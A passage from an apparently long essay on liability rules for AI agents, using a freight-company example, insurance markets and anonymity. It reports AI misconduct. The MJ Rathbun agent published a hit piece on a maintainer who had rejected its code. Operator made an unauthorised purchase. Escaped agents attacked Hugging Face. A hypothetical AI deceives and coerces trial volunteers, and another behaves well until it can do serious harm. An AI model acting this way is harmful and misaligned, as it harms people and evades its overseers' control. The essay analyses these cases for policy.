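Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of harm with those safeguards, *q* is the chance that someone identifies the firm and a court holds it liable, and *S* is the penalty. These two probabilities replace Becker's single one because a careless firm may get through the year without an accident, and a firm that causes one may never have to pay the penalty.

Suppose the freight company has three options. It can run the agent as it comes, add basic safeguards (a restricted account and an automatic stop), or add full safeguards, which include a second system that checks every booking.

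| Safeguards | Cost | Chance of harm | Total cost to society | Firm's total if it pays $10m one time in four | Firm's total if it pays $40m one time in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1.0m | $0.25m | $1.0m |
| Basic | $0.2m | 4% | $0.6m | $0.3m | $0.6m |
| Full | $0.45m | 3% | $0.75m | $0.525m | $0.75m |

Basic safeguards are best for society. They cost $0.2m and leave expected losses of 0.04 × $10m = $0.4m. Full safeguards cost $0.25m more but reduce expected losses by only $0.1m.

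The company's totals change if it pays only one time in four, perhaps because victims often cannot trace the agent or prove their case. Basic safeguards would then cost $0.2m but reduce its expected liability by only $0.15m, so it buys no safeguards. Dividing the harm by *q*, the probability that the company pays, gives a penalty of $10m ÷ 0.25 = $40m, which makes the company's totals match society's again.

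The penalty does not have to be exactly $40m for the company to choose the right safeguards. At *q* = 0.25, any penalty between about $13.3m and $100m leads it to choose the basic option. It would also choose that option at the original $10m penalty if *q* rose above one third. Better records of which agent belongs to whom could therefore have the same effect as a larger penalty by raising *q*, and they would not depend on the company having $40m to lose.

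### How carefully, and how much

The table assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, if the court sets the standard of care at basic safeguards, a company that has them spends $0.2m and owes nothing even if an accident happens. A company without them faces an expected bill of $0.25m, given the ordinary $10m penalty and the same one-in-four chance of paying. The company therefore buys the safeguards even without a multiplied penalty, because meeting the standard removes the whole bill.

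This advantage disappears if fault is hard to prove. If having to prove a breach cut the chance that the company pays to one in eight, its expected bill would drop to $0.125m and it would go without the precaution. *Acting with AI* (2026) generally favors assigning liability according to how a person and an AI system worked together, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better where evidence of that interaction is unavailable.

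Negligence has another weakness, which is Shavell's main subject. Drivers who meet the standard of care still hit pedestrians occasionally, and more driving means more accidents. Since careful drivers owe nothing, they have no reason to count those accidents when they decide whether to take the car out on a whim. Shavell writes *y* for the amount of an activity, *a*(*x*, *y*) for its benefit to the injurer after the cost of care, and *l*(*x*) for the expected losses from each unit. Society does best when

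*a*(*x*, *y*) − *y* × *l*(*x*)

is as large as possible. Under strict liability this is also the injurer's own payoff, so he chooses both the right care and the right amount. Under negligence he takes due care and then keeps only *a*(*x*, *y*), so he expands the activity until the last unit brings him no benefit at all.

A year's deployment with basic safeguards costs the freight company $0.6m under strict liability with full enforcement, so the company will run the agent only where the work is worth more than that. Under negligence, the same deployment costs the company $0.2m. If the work brought in $0.3m, the company would earn $0.1m, but society as a whole would be $0.3m worse off.

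Cheap copies widen the gap. Each additional lorry needs a driver and fuel, which limits how many trips a careful haulier makes. A second copy of an agent can reuse the same account rules and the same automatic stop, so if the $0.2m was a one-off engineering cost, the next copy costs little more than its computing time. Under negligence the company could add a copy that brings in a few hundred dollars and imposes another $0.4m of expected losses on the ports. (This follows Shavell in assuming that doubling an activity doubles the expected losses.)

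The right level of care also depends on the number of copies. If the company can reuse the full safeguards too, they cost an extra $0.25m in total and save $0.1m per copy, so they are worth the extra money only if the company runs at least three copies. A court that set the standard in a case about a single agent would therefore set it too low for a company running three hundred.

Shavell suggests that courts can partly compensate by demanding more care than would otherwise be efficient, since costly care discourages the activity. With software, this restrains use only if the safeguards add to the cost of each run. Courts could in principle judge the amount of activity directly, but they would have to decide, for example, how many miles a person ought to drive, and Shavell doubts they are competent to do so. An operator's logs would make it easy to prove how many times an agent ran, but a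 judge would still have to decide how many runs were too many.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil applies this reasoning to AI developers. If he runs someone over in his SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether he needed such a big car. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, without asking whether it was reasonable to train and deploy a poorly understood system at all. He proposes extending to AI the strict liability that already applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

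Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). He thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Strict liability also normally requires an activity to be uncommon, and the use of AI agents is becoming more common. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts should drop this requirement. His earlier model suggests that a widespread activity is more concerning, because more people are doing too much of it.

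The case for strict liability is weaker when the victims are customers. If they know the risk, they will pay less for a risky service, and Shavell shows that negligence then leads to the right amount of use as well. The car rental firms that relied on PocketOS were customers, but few of them can have known that a coding agent needed only one token to reach their bookings. Victims can also take precautions, such as patching a server. Shavell proves that no liability rule can then give both sides the right incentives about how much to do, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. He concludes that strict liability, with a defence for the victim's carelessness, is better when restraining the injurers' activity matters more than restraining the victims'. That rule is probably the better one here, because victims such as ports have to keep unloading ships.

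### Making the developer pay

A penalty on the developer can still affect how much operators use an agent, because it changes the price. In Shavell's taxi example, strictly liable drivers raise their fares by the expected cost of accidents, and passengers take fewer rides. *Liability for Robots II* (2022) finds a similar effect for "manufacturer residual liability", under which the manufacturer pays for accidents that happen when nobody using the robot was careless. This makes safer robots relatively cheap and drives unsafe ones off the market. Operators then use robots the right amount because the price includes the expected cost of these accidents.

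*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a less encouraging result. It models the effects of making a provider liable for accidents when other companies build on its AI system. Liability directly raises safety investment, but it also cuts everyone's profits, which reduces what they can afford to invest. Which effect is larger depends on the form of the accident costs. In one case, investment and profits do not change, because the provider recovers the cost of its liability through higher access fees.

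Higher fees do not necessarily mean failure, since the taxi example depends on them. But a fee restrains use only if it rises with use. If the provider charged the freight company a flat annual fee that included the expected cost of accidents, the company would have no reason to run fewer copies once it had paid. The fee should also be lower for operators who take precautions. Otherwise, the freight company will pay for its rivals' carelessness and gain nothing from its own restricted account.

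Making one party liable and excusing the rest is risky. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's later work to argue that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party not exposed to liability will do too little to reduce it. In its example, the person who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, but the designer of the memory layer that caused the error is not.

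A firm's market power also affects how it responds to liability. Shavell's sellers compete, so their prices settle at cost. Langlais and Li instead model a monopolist that develops robots with an autonomous mode and a human-driven mode. They find that the effects of liability rules on output and autonomy depend on the size of the market. They rank the rules by how many robots the firm sells and how autonomous it makes them, and extensive strict liability never ranks first. But a rule that reduces both might still be desirable if the robots are dangerous.

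### The decisions a penalty can reach

A penalty first affects a firm's decision to deploy an agent. A freight company that expects to pay for accidents may keep a clerk on the bookings, or let the agent deal with only two of its twenty ports. Weil thinks negligence law mostly doesn't cover this decision. Calo is slightly more hopeful, since he says a plaintiff could attack a product's release as careless. A court might therefore examine a launch that skipped testing, even if it would not ask whether the product was worth launching.

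Changing an agent's permissions is often the cheapest precaution. PocketOS could have lost much less if the token its agent found had covered only the test environment. Such a restriction is a preset limit, which someone sets before the agent starts and which works even if nobody is watching. Even a cheap precaution is worthwhile to a firm only if the expected penalty is large enough. The restaurant group's $300 network restriction was worth buying to prevent $600 of expected losses, but a group that expected to pay for only one accident in four would save just $150 by buying it, and so would leave the network open.

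Penalties can discourage monitoring, because the logs that help a company spot a problem also help a victim sue. Suppose that the freight company already has basic safeguards, and that free monitoring software would cut the chance of harm from 4% to 3% but raise the company's chance of having to pay for any harm from one in four to one in two. Under strict liability, its expected payment would rise from $0.1m to $0.15m. The company would therefore have a financial reason to reject the software, even though it would make the ports safer.

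One answer is to count missing records against the company. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, suggests that legislatures presume a developer liable if the victim shows that an agent departed from industry best practice or published reliability methods. The developer could avoid liability by showing that it had complied with the applicable standards or, where none existed, had kept reasonable safeguards, and it would need its logs to show this. The same rule for operators would give the freight company a reason to install the monitoring software.

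The company also has to decide when the agent should stop. It can set a rule in advance, such as halting after one rejected login, or leave the decision to a person, who may act too slowly. Stopping too easily wastes money because unfinished bookings are worth nothing. A larger expected penalty justifies stopping on weaker evidence of trouble.

Penalties are less effective at getting firms to research safer agents. Shavell points out that under negligence, firms will do too little of anything a court leaves out of the standard of care, such as research into safety technology. Strict liability would help, but Weil concedes that it would not be enough, because safety research is a public good. A developer that pays for it captures only a small part of the benefit when its competitors can use the results. He suggests prizes and subsidies to encourage it.

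### Harm that nobody predicted

A penalty cannot improve a firm's decisions if the firm has no idea what its agent will do. Krook makes a version of this objection about users, who cannot always foresee the hundreds of decisions an agent may take after one prompt. Haykel adds that developers and operators have few agreed standards to follow, so a court has no baseline for judging reasonable care.

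To choose between the rows of the table, the freight company needs only a rough idea of how often such agents cause trouble and how much a restricted account helps. It does not have to predict which schedule its agent will corrupt or how. Employers are in a similar position with staff. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares the imperfect decisions of AI systems with those of people and rejects the common claim that unpredictability makes existing liability rules inadequate.

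Haykel describes an incident that supports Herbosch's argument. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his authorisation. OpenAI had already built a safeguard to stop the agent from taking irreversible actions, such as payments, without permission. The safeguard failed, but it shows that the company had foreseen this kind of harm.

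*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes evidence that a court could use in such cases. A developer would have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care if it never tested its system by attacking it, or if users could easily get around its safeguards when sturdier ones were feasible. If an AI system produces its own risk estimates, a court could use them as the probabilities in Judge Hand's test. Krook adds that, once industries have standards for agents, a court could measure a user against the common practices of its industry.

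For some agents, nobody may be able to say whether a given safeguard helps, but a penalty can still make a company use such an agent less or keep it away from anything valuable. Weil argues that a developer should sometimes hold back a model until safety techniques improve, even if it has already adopted the best ones available. Negligence law gives the developer little reason to wait if it can defend itself by showing that it followed best practice. Unpredictability therefore strengthens the case for strict liability over standards of care. Strict liability doesn't remove every difficulty, because even for tigers and dynamite it covers only foreseeable harms that arise from the danger of the activity.

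### Useful agents that nobody deploys

Strict liability might also stop companies from deploying agents that do more good than harm. Weil replies that if an agent's benefits exceed its risks, customers should be willing to pay a price that includes the expected damages. Liability would then slow deployment only when the expected harm comes close to the benefits, which is when society should want caution.

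That reply holds when the company and its customers receive all the benefits. Suppose a deployment of the port agent is worth $0.5m to the freight company and $0.3m to people who pay nothing for it, such as residents who breathe cleaner air because fewer lorries idle at the gate. The benefits total $0.8m and the cost to society is $0.6m, so the deployment should go ahead. Under strict liability the company bears the full $0.6m, which is more than its own $0.5m benefit, so it cancels the deployment. Under negligence it bears only $0.2m and proceeds.

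Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends a negligence standard for foundation models partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders than strict liability does. The argument is strongest for uses like medical research, where much of the value goes to people who never deal with the developer. It is much weaker for an agent that places a restaurant's fish orders. A government could also keep strict liability and subsidise the useful deployments, although it would have to identify them first.

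Mistakes about the size of the penalty matter more for the decision to deploy than for the choice of safeguards. If a court multiplied the $10m harm by four but the company paid half the time, basic safeguards would still be its cheapest option. But a deployment would cost it $1.0m instead of $0.6m, so it would turn down work worth $0.8m that society would be better off having. If the penalty were $14m at the original one-in-four chance, the company would still buy the right safeguards, but it would run the agent for any job worth more than $0.34m, including some work that society would be better off without.

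The right liability rule may depend on what the AI is used for. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes a no-fault compensation scheme, modelled on workers' compensation, for some AI harms. For financial and legal AI, he prefers existing tort and fiduciary duties, with strict liability for failures to carry out a client's instructions.

### Catastrophes too large to compensate

A company might be able to pay for the $10m harm considered so far. Weil's main concern is harm that nobody could pay for. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance. The developer would therefore have no financial reason to care whether one million or ten million people died. After human extinction, no one would be left to bring a lawsuit. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the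 paper in which Weil sets out his proposal, states in its abstract that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such scenarios.

Weil's solution is to charge the developer for the catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, and deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, and Weil would add punitive damages because the developer deployed a system that would deceive and coerce people, and a more capable system with the same flaw might have waited for a chance to do something far worse.

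Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's award:

punitive award = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> ÷ *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> ÷ *E*<sub>A</sub>)

*N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm one would have expected from the system. *E*<sub>P</sub> measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

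Suppose the port agent, with basic safeguards, also creates a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe whose harm society values at $1 trillion. *N* is then $1m, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is 4% of $10m, or $0.4m. If a single plaintiff suffers the whole $10m loss from an accident, the first ratio is $10m divided by $0.4m, or 25. With an average connection to the catastrophe, the punitive award is 25 times *N*, or $25m, on top of the ordinary $10m. The accident has a 4% chance of happening, so the company expects to pay $1m in punitive damages, which equals *N*. If port accidents had half the average connection, the punitive award would be $12.5m.

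The calculation depends on using *expected* compensable harm in the denominator. Weil suggests that a court could estimate it from the harm the system has actually done, which may be reasonable for a product with thousands of users and many small accidents. But in the port example the actual harm is $10m, so the award would fall to $1m and the company's expected punitive damages to $40,000.

*N* is much harder to estimate. Weil proposes that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then test whether it is capable of each and, if so, how likely it would be to do it. Adding up the results would give a lower bound, because the evaluators may have missed some ways. Juries would choose a figure with the help of expert witnesses. He accepts that there may be no single correct number, and a reasonable range could easily run from one in a million to one in a thousand. Over that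 range, the award in the port case would go from $25m to $25bn.

Weil still prefers the proposal to the position Anthropic took in a letter about SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI. Anthropic favoured holding developers liable after an actual catastrophe if their safety plans fell short of best practice and this contributed to the harm. Weil objected that best practice might be inadequate and that nobody could sue after the worst catastrophes. Harvard College (2026) announced a February 2026 talk in which he was due to combine punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

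Developers might also respond by preventing small accidents without reducing the larger danger. If an agent never caused a compensable injury, no plaintiff could bring the case that triggers punitive damages. Weil acknowledges this problem in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and answers that the formula should give heavy weight to the connection between the injury and the catastrophe. That would make it unprofitable to prevent only the unrelated accidents. It would not help against a developer that prevented every small accident, or against an AI system that behaved well until it could do serious damage.

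The company must be able to pay even a perfectly calculated award. Weil calculates that if there were 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. With only ten, the limit would be ten times that sum, and he doubts that developers would then have enough reason to reduce the most extreme risks. If warning shots turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval before deployment, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

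## When the operator escapes the cost: insolvency, insurance, contracts and anonymity

Suppose the freight company has $3m in assets, and every port it harms can trace the agent and win in court. After an accident the company owes $10m but can pay only $3m before it goes bankrupt. The table compares its expected costs with those of richer companies.

| Safeguards | Cost | Chance of harm | Total with ample assets | Total with $5m | Total with $3m |
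|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1.0m | $0.50m | $0.30m |
| Basic | $0.2m | 4% | $0.6m | $0.40m | $0.32m |
| Full | $0.45m | 3% | $0.75m | $0.60m | $0.54m |

Like the company that expected to pay only one time in four, the $3m company buys no safeguards. A larger penalty or better records could have persuaded the first company to buy them. Neither would persuade the $3m company, because it already pays every time and would lose the same $3m under a $40m judgment.

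Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility that has only $100m to lose and so builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may also spend too little on safety once the plant is running. The freight company likewise skips the safeguards and runs the agent for any job worth more than $0.30m, although the ports can expect to lose $1.0m.

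Negligence liability works better than strict liability in this example. Meeting the standard of care, again set at basic safeguards, costs $0.2m, which is less than the company's expected bill of $0.30m. Negligence liability leads any company with more than $2m to buy the basic safeguards, while strict liability does so only for companies with more than about $3.3m. This counts against strict liability for small operators, at least where victims can prove carelessness.

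A rich company can also make itself judgment-proof. A freight group with $500m could run its agent through a subsidiary that holds $3m. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the parent pay. Shavell thinks this reduces risk if the parent has assets and can control what the subsidiary does. A parent that sets the agent's permissions clearly has that control.

Governments could instead require operators to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such a rule can help, but that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. A company with $9.9m already has almost the right incentives, so excluding it would prevent few bad deployments and would also block some good ones. Regulators can also order specific safeguards if they know which ones are needed. The threat of prison is another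 option for people who would not take enough care if they could lose only their money.

### Premiums that depend on care

Insurance lets a company exchange a loss it could never pay for a premium it can. Suppose the $3m company insured itself for the full $10m. An insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would charge $1.0m a year without safeguards and $0.4m with the basic ones. Adding the $0.2m cost of the basic safeguards brings the total to $0.6m, which is still less than $1.0m, so the company would choose them.

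But the operator would not buy the policy voluntarily. Going without both insurance and safeguards costs it only $0.30m, and seven-tenths of any premium would cover losses that it could otherwise leave to the ports. This is the case for making insurance compulsory, as it already is for most American drivers.

Compulsory insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer cannot observe its safeguards. The insurer then has to charge every company the same premium, so a fully insured company gains nothing by spending $0.2m on the basic safeguards. The insurer expects companies not to buy them and charges $1.0m. Without insurance, the company with $5m would have bought them to protect its own money. The high premium still stops it from running the agent for jobs worth less than $1.0m.

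Shavell expects insurers to oversee safety devices well, because they can inspect them cheaply, but to oversee behaviour badly, such as how well a utility trains its staff. A restricted account resembles a device because an inspector can test it, but a supervisor's habit of reading the agent's alerts is behaviour. Agents are also harder to insure than buildings in one respect, because an operator can widen an agent's permissions right after an inspection.

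Most insurers currently know little about what their customers' agents do. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may come from "silent" cover, policies that neither include nor exclude the risk. AIUC sells insurance for agents, so it benefits if older policies look inadequate. If the estimate is roughly right, most insured operators are in the flat-premium case, because they pay the same for a restricted agent as for an unrestricted one.

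AIUC insures only agents that meet its safety standard, and outside evaluators test them every quarter, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system does worse. These policies are still small, with limits of $2m to $50m according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. That would cover the port accident but not a disaster.

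Insuring AI operators may not make them more careful. CSIS cites a 2025 study of cyber insurance by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that insurers mostly competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make customers improve their security. CSIS blames this on insurers being unable to see inside their customers' systems. It recommends that governments license independent organisations to inspect AI systems, an idea from the nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS paper. Connecticut plans to license up to five such organisations in a pilot that begins in July 2027.

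### Insurers that exclude AI

Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI losses. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which normally includes libel. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI that includes any trained system that can create content or responses, including code, so the exclusions would apply to most of today's agents.

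Berkley's wording is broader. It excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentions AI in the complaint.

It is less clear how many customers have lost cover. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed for exclusions, including Chubb and Travelers, and cites a report that state regulators approved over 80% of the requests. But insurers do not have to use the exclusions they get approved, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them when he was interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted in the same article, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will cover AI risks for an extra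 charge to win customers from rivals that exclude them.

Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) says that cyber or property insurance may still cover business interruption from AI, such as the failure of a logistics platform. After the Hugging Face break-in, however, one post-mortem advised security chiefs to check how their policies define "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors might not cover a rogue agent.

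An insurance exclusion can make a wealthy operator more careful, because it has to pay for accidents itself. CSIS worries that companies will be too careful, treating uninsurable uses of AI as forbidden and giving up useful ones. Neither effect is strong for the company with $3m. It buys no safeguards whether or not it can get insurance, and an accident leaves the port $7m short.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars cited by CSIS, argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a separate market will develop, as it did for cyber risks. They may be right that coverage will be available, but the cyber market took about twenty years to mature, and Schwarcz and Wolff's findings suggest that a mature market does not necessarily make its customers careful.

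### The nuclear model

The usual model for insuring against catastrophes is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which the US Congress passed because private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power on their own. CSIS says each reactor operator carries a first layer of private cover. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a second layer, and the federal government backs both. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to require AI companies to insure themselves on this model. AIUC's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* outlines a version with about $500m of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. Even the first layer would be hard to obtain, since OpenAI had reportedly secured only up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025.

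An industry pool gives each developer less reason to prevent its own accidents, but much more reason to demand inspections of the others. Suppose that ten developers shared equally in a $20bn pool, and that one developer's agents used up all of it. That developer would pay $2bn and its nine competitors would pay $18bn between them. Charging careless developers a larger share would help, but someone would still have to observe how careful they were.

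CSIS points out that America has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. One faulty model could also harm thousands of insured companies at once, but insurers rely on losses being mostly independent. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event raised the same difficulty and added that AI changes too fast for insurers to price its risks easily.

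These objections are weaker for the few companies that train the most capable models, because those companies are easy to identify and the shared risk begins with their models. A scheme like compulsory car insurance would suit restaurants and freight companies better, because there are many operators and ordinary insurers can pay for most of the accidents. Premiums would still need to be lower for operators that use restricted accounts.

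### Contracts between developers and operators

A developer can also use a contract to avoid paying. Besides the "solely responsible" terms that Dickinson Wright describes, providers commonly cap what they owe. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Major providers promise to protect customers against some intellectual property claims, but not against claims over harms such as a cyberattack by an agent.

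Suppose the freight company pays a developer $50,000 a year for its agent. If a port wins $10m from the freight company, the freight company can recover at most $50,000 from the developer, because it agreed to cap the developer's liability at that amount. Two companies generally cannot sign away a third party's right to sue, so the port can still sue the developer for negligence or product liability, though it would have to prove its claim.

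A developer that loses such a case may try to recover the damages from its customer if their contract includes an indemnity (a promise to reimburse). But if the damages are $10m and the customer has only $3m, the developer would have to pay at least $7m itself. This risk gives the developer a reason to care about who its customers are and how they use the agent.

Shifting the cost to the operator makes sense for careless permissions, which the operator controls, but much less sense for a flaw in the agent. Suppose the developer could reduce the chance of harm from 10% to 4% by spending $20,000 per customer. This would reduce expected harm by $600,000, but if the developer's only exposure were the capped payment of $50,000, the developer would save just $3,000 (6% of $50,000) and would leave the flaw in place.

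In theory, bargaining solves this if the freight company can tell the two agents apart before it buys and has a choice of suppliers. The company faces the port's claim, so it would pay another $20,000 for the safer agent. But telling the agents apart is hard for a company without engineers. CSIS says that even large companies report accepting terms from AI providers that they would refuse from other vendors, because only a few firms sell frontier models.

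A better contract would make each side responsible for what it controls. The operator would answer for the permissions it grants, and the cap on the developer's liability would not apply to faults that only the developer could find or fix. Small customers are unlikely to negotiate these terms on their own. The AI LEAD Act would help them by restricting developers' use of contract terms to limit liability.

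### Operators nobody can find

These rules do not help a victim who does not know whom to sue. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because it was clearly the work of an AI. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had published about him. It had searched his earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy and accused him of prejudice and selfishness.

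Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that nobody claimed the agent at first, and that its operator eventually came forward without giving a name. The operator called the project a social experiment in whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file included the instruction "Don't stand down". The operator denied ordering the hit piece or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

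Shambaugh cannot verify this account. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The difference would matter in court, because the first possibility suggests carelessness and the others suggest intent. The operator's messages to the agent could probably show which is true, but a court cannot order an unknown person to produce them.

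The operator could have prevented the attack by spending a few minutes reading each of the agent's posts before it went online. An operator who expects to remain anonymous has no financial reason to do so.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who cannot pay from those whom nobody can find, two groups that earlier writers had often lumped together. In practice, the second problem soon leads to the first, because the penalty for injurers who are found has to rise to make up for those who escape. If victims could trace only one operator in a hundred, the penalty for a $50,000 harm would have to be $5m, which few hobbyists could pay.

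Agents make it easy to hide in several ways:

- **Several providers.** MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from different companies, so no company saw everything the agent did. Each still had part of the record.
- **Open-weight models.** Anyone can download these models and run them on their own hardware. There may be no provider with an account name or a log, and many people may have modified the model since its release.
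- **Companies with hidden owners.** A shell company with $500 in the bank gives a victim a name to sue but no money to collect. Shavell noted in 1986 that American states typically did not require a new company to have any minimum capital.
- **Chains of agents.** When one company's agent passes work to another's, the operator may not know which agents it has used, as Srinivasan points out.

When a chain of companies is involved, one solution is joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole loss from any responsible party. Suppose three companies are equally to blame for the $10m port accident and one has vanished. If each pays only its own share, the port recovers about $6.7m. Under joint and several liability it can recover the full $10m, and the two remaining companies have a reason to check whose agents their own agents deal with.

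### Identifiers and activity records

The more general fix is to require identifiers and logs for every agent, not only those in chains, and to make each identifier traceable to the agent's operator. Srinivasan notes that much of the technology is already under development. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology made agent identity a research priority in February 2026. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published standard formats for logging agents' actions, but no law requires operators to use them.

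An identifier works only if websites and other services refuse agents without one. GitHub, where MJ Rathbun submitted its code, could require one before letting an agent post, and a port could require one in its booking system. But an agent can get around this by pretending to be a person. Impersonation also happens in reverse, and Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The identifier also has to be hard to steal, because otherwise victims will sue the wrong person.

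The main drawback of making operators traceable is the loss of privacy. An agent that handles someone's email and shopping produces a log of that person's life, including messages from people who never agreed to be logged. A public register of operators would also expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a whistleblower who uses an agent to search leaked documents. Shambaugh found clues to the location of MJ Rathbun's operator but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. Some anonymity also comes from sensible precautions. That operator gave the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine to keep personal data from leaking, which also made the operator harder to trace.

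A system like car number plates could be a compromise. Anyone can read a car's plate, but a registry keeps the owner's name. An agent could likewise carry a public code while a registrar held the operator's name and released it only under a court order. Operators could keep the logs themselves for a limited time, and courts could assume the worst if an operator deleted them early. The registry would still be a tempting target for hackers, and a government could abuse it. That risk may well be worth taking for an agent that can post in public or spend money, but probably not for one that only summarises its owner's reading.

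### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center make a similar distinction. They borrow from medieval English animal law, which treated animals according to how dangerous they were and whether they had an owner who could answer for them. The table follows Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*.

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can answer for it |
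|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | "Pomeranian", such as a city's advice chatbot: the owner fixes mistakes and compensates victims | "Fox", such as a widely copied open model that gives bad coding advice: mostly tolerated |
| **High risk** | "Pit bull", such as a system that prioritises emergency patients: closer regulation, with a liable owner | "Wolf", such as a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents: kept away from anything dangerous |

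Weinstock proposes that the most dangerous systems carry digital "dog tags" that state their owner, permissions and capabilities. This would confine most of the loss of privacy to the operators of those systems. But it would have missed MJ Rathbun, an agent that looked like a harmless coding assistant until it attacked someone. An agent's risk depends partly on what its operator lets it do, so it might be better to require tags for agents that can publish under their own names than to rely on a general judgement that a system is dangerous.

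The ownership test can also be misapplied or exploited. In the scheme's terms, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were escaped pit bulls, because they had an owner, OpenAI, which admitted responsibility within days and has plenty of assets. Harvard Magazine nonetheless presents the attack as one version of the wolf scenario. MJ Rathbun also had an owner, who chose to stay hidden. If regulators tolerate foxes, an operator can get lenient treatment for a low-risk agent by hiding, so the rules should be stricter for an agent whose owner is missing by choice.

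For agents that nobody can trace, Weinstock suggests compensating victims from industry-funded insurance pools or government funds. He also suggests holding the agents themselves liable, as the law does with corporations, although an agent without assets would be as judgment-proof as a shell company. New Jersey and New York have long had funds for people injured by drivers who cannot pay. A similar fund for AI agents would help victims but put no pressure on the operators who caused the harm. If AI developers and the platforms that host agents had to finance it, they would at least save money by making operators easier to find.

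## Personal penalties for executives and supervisors

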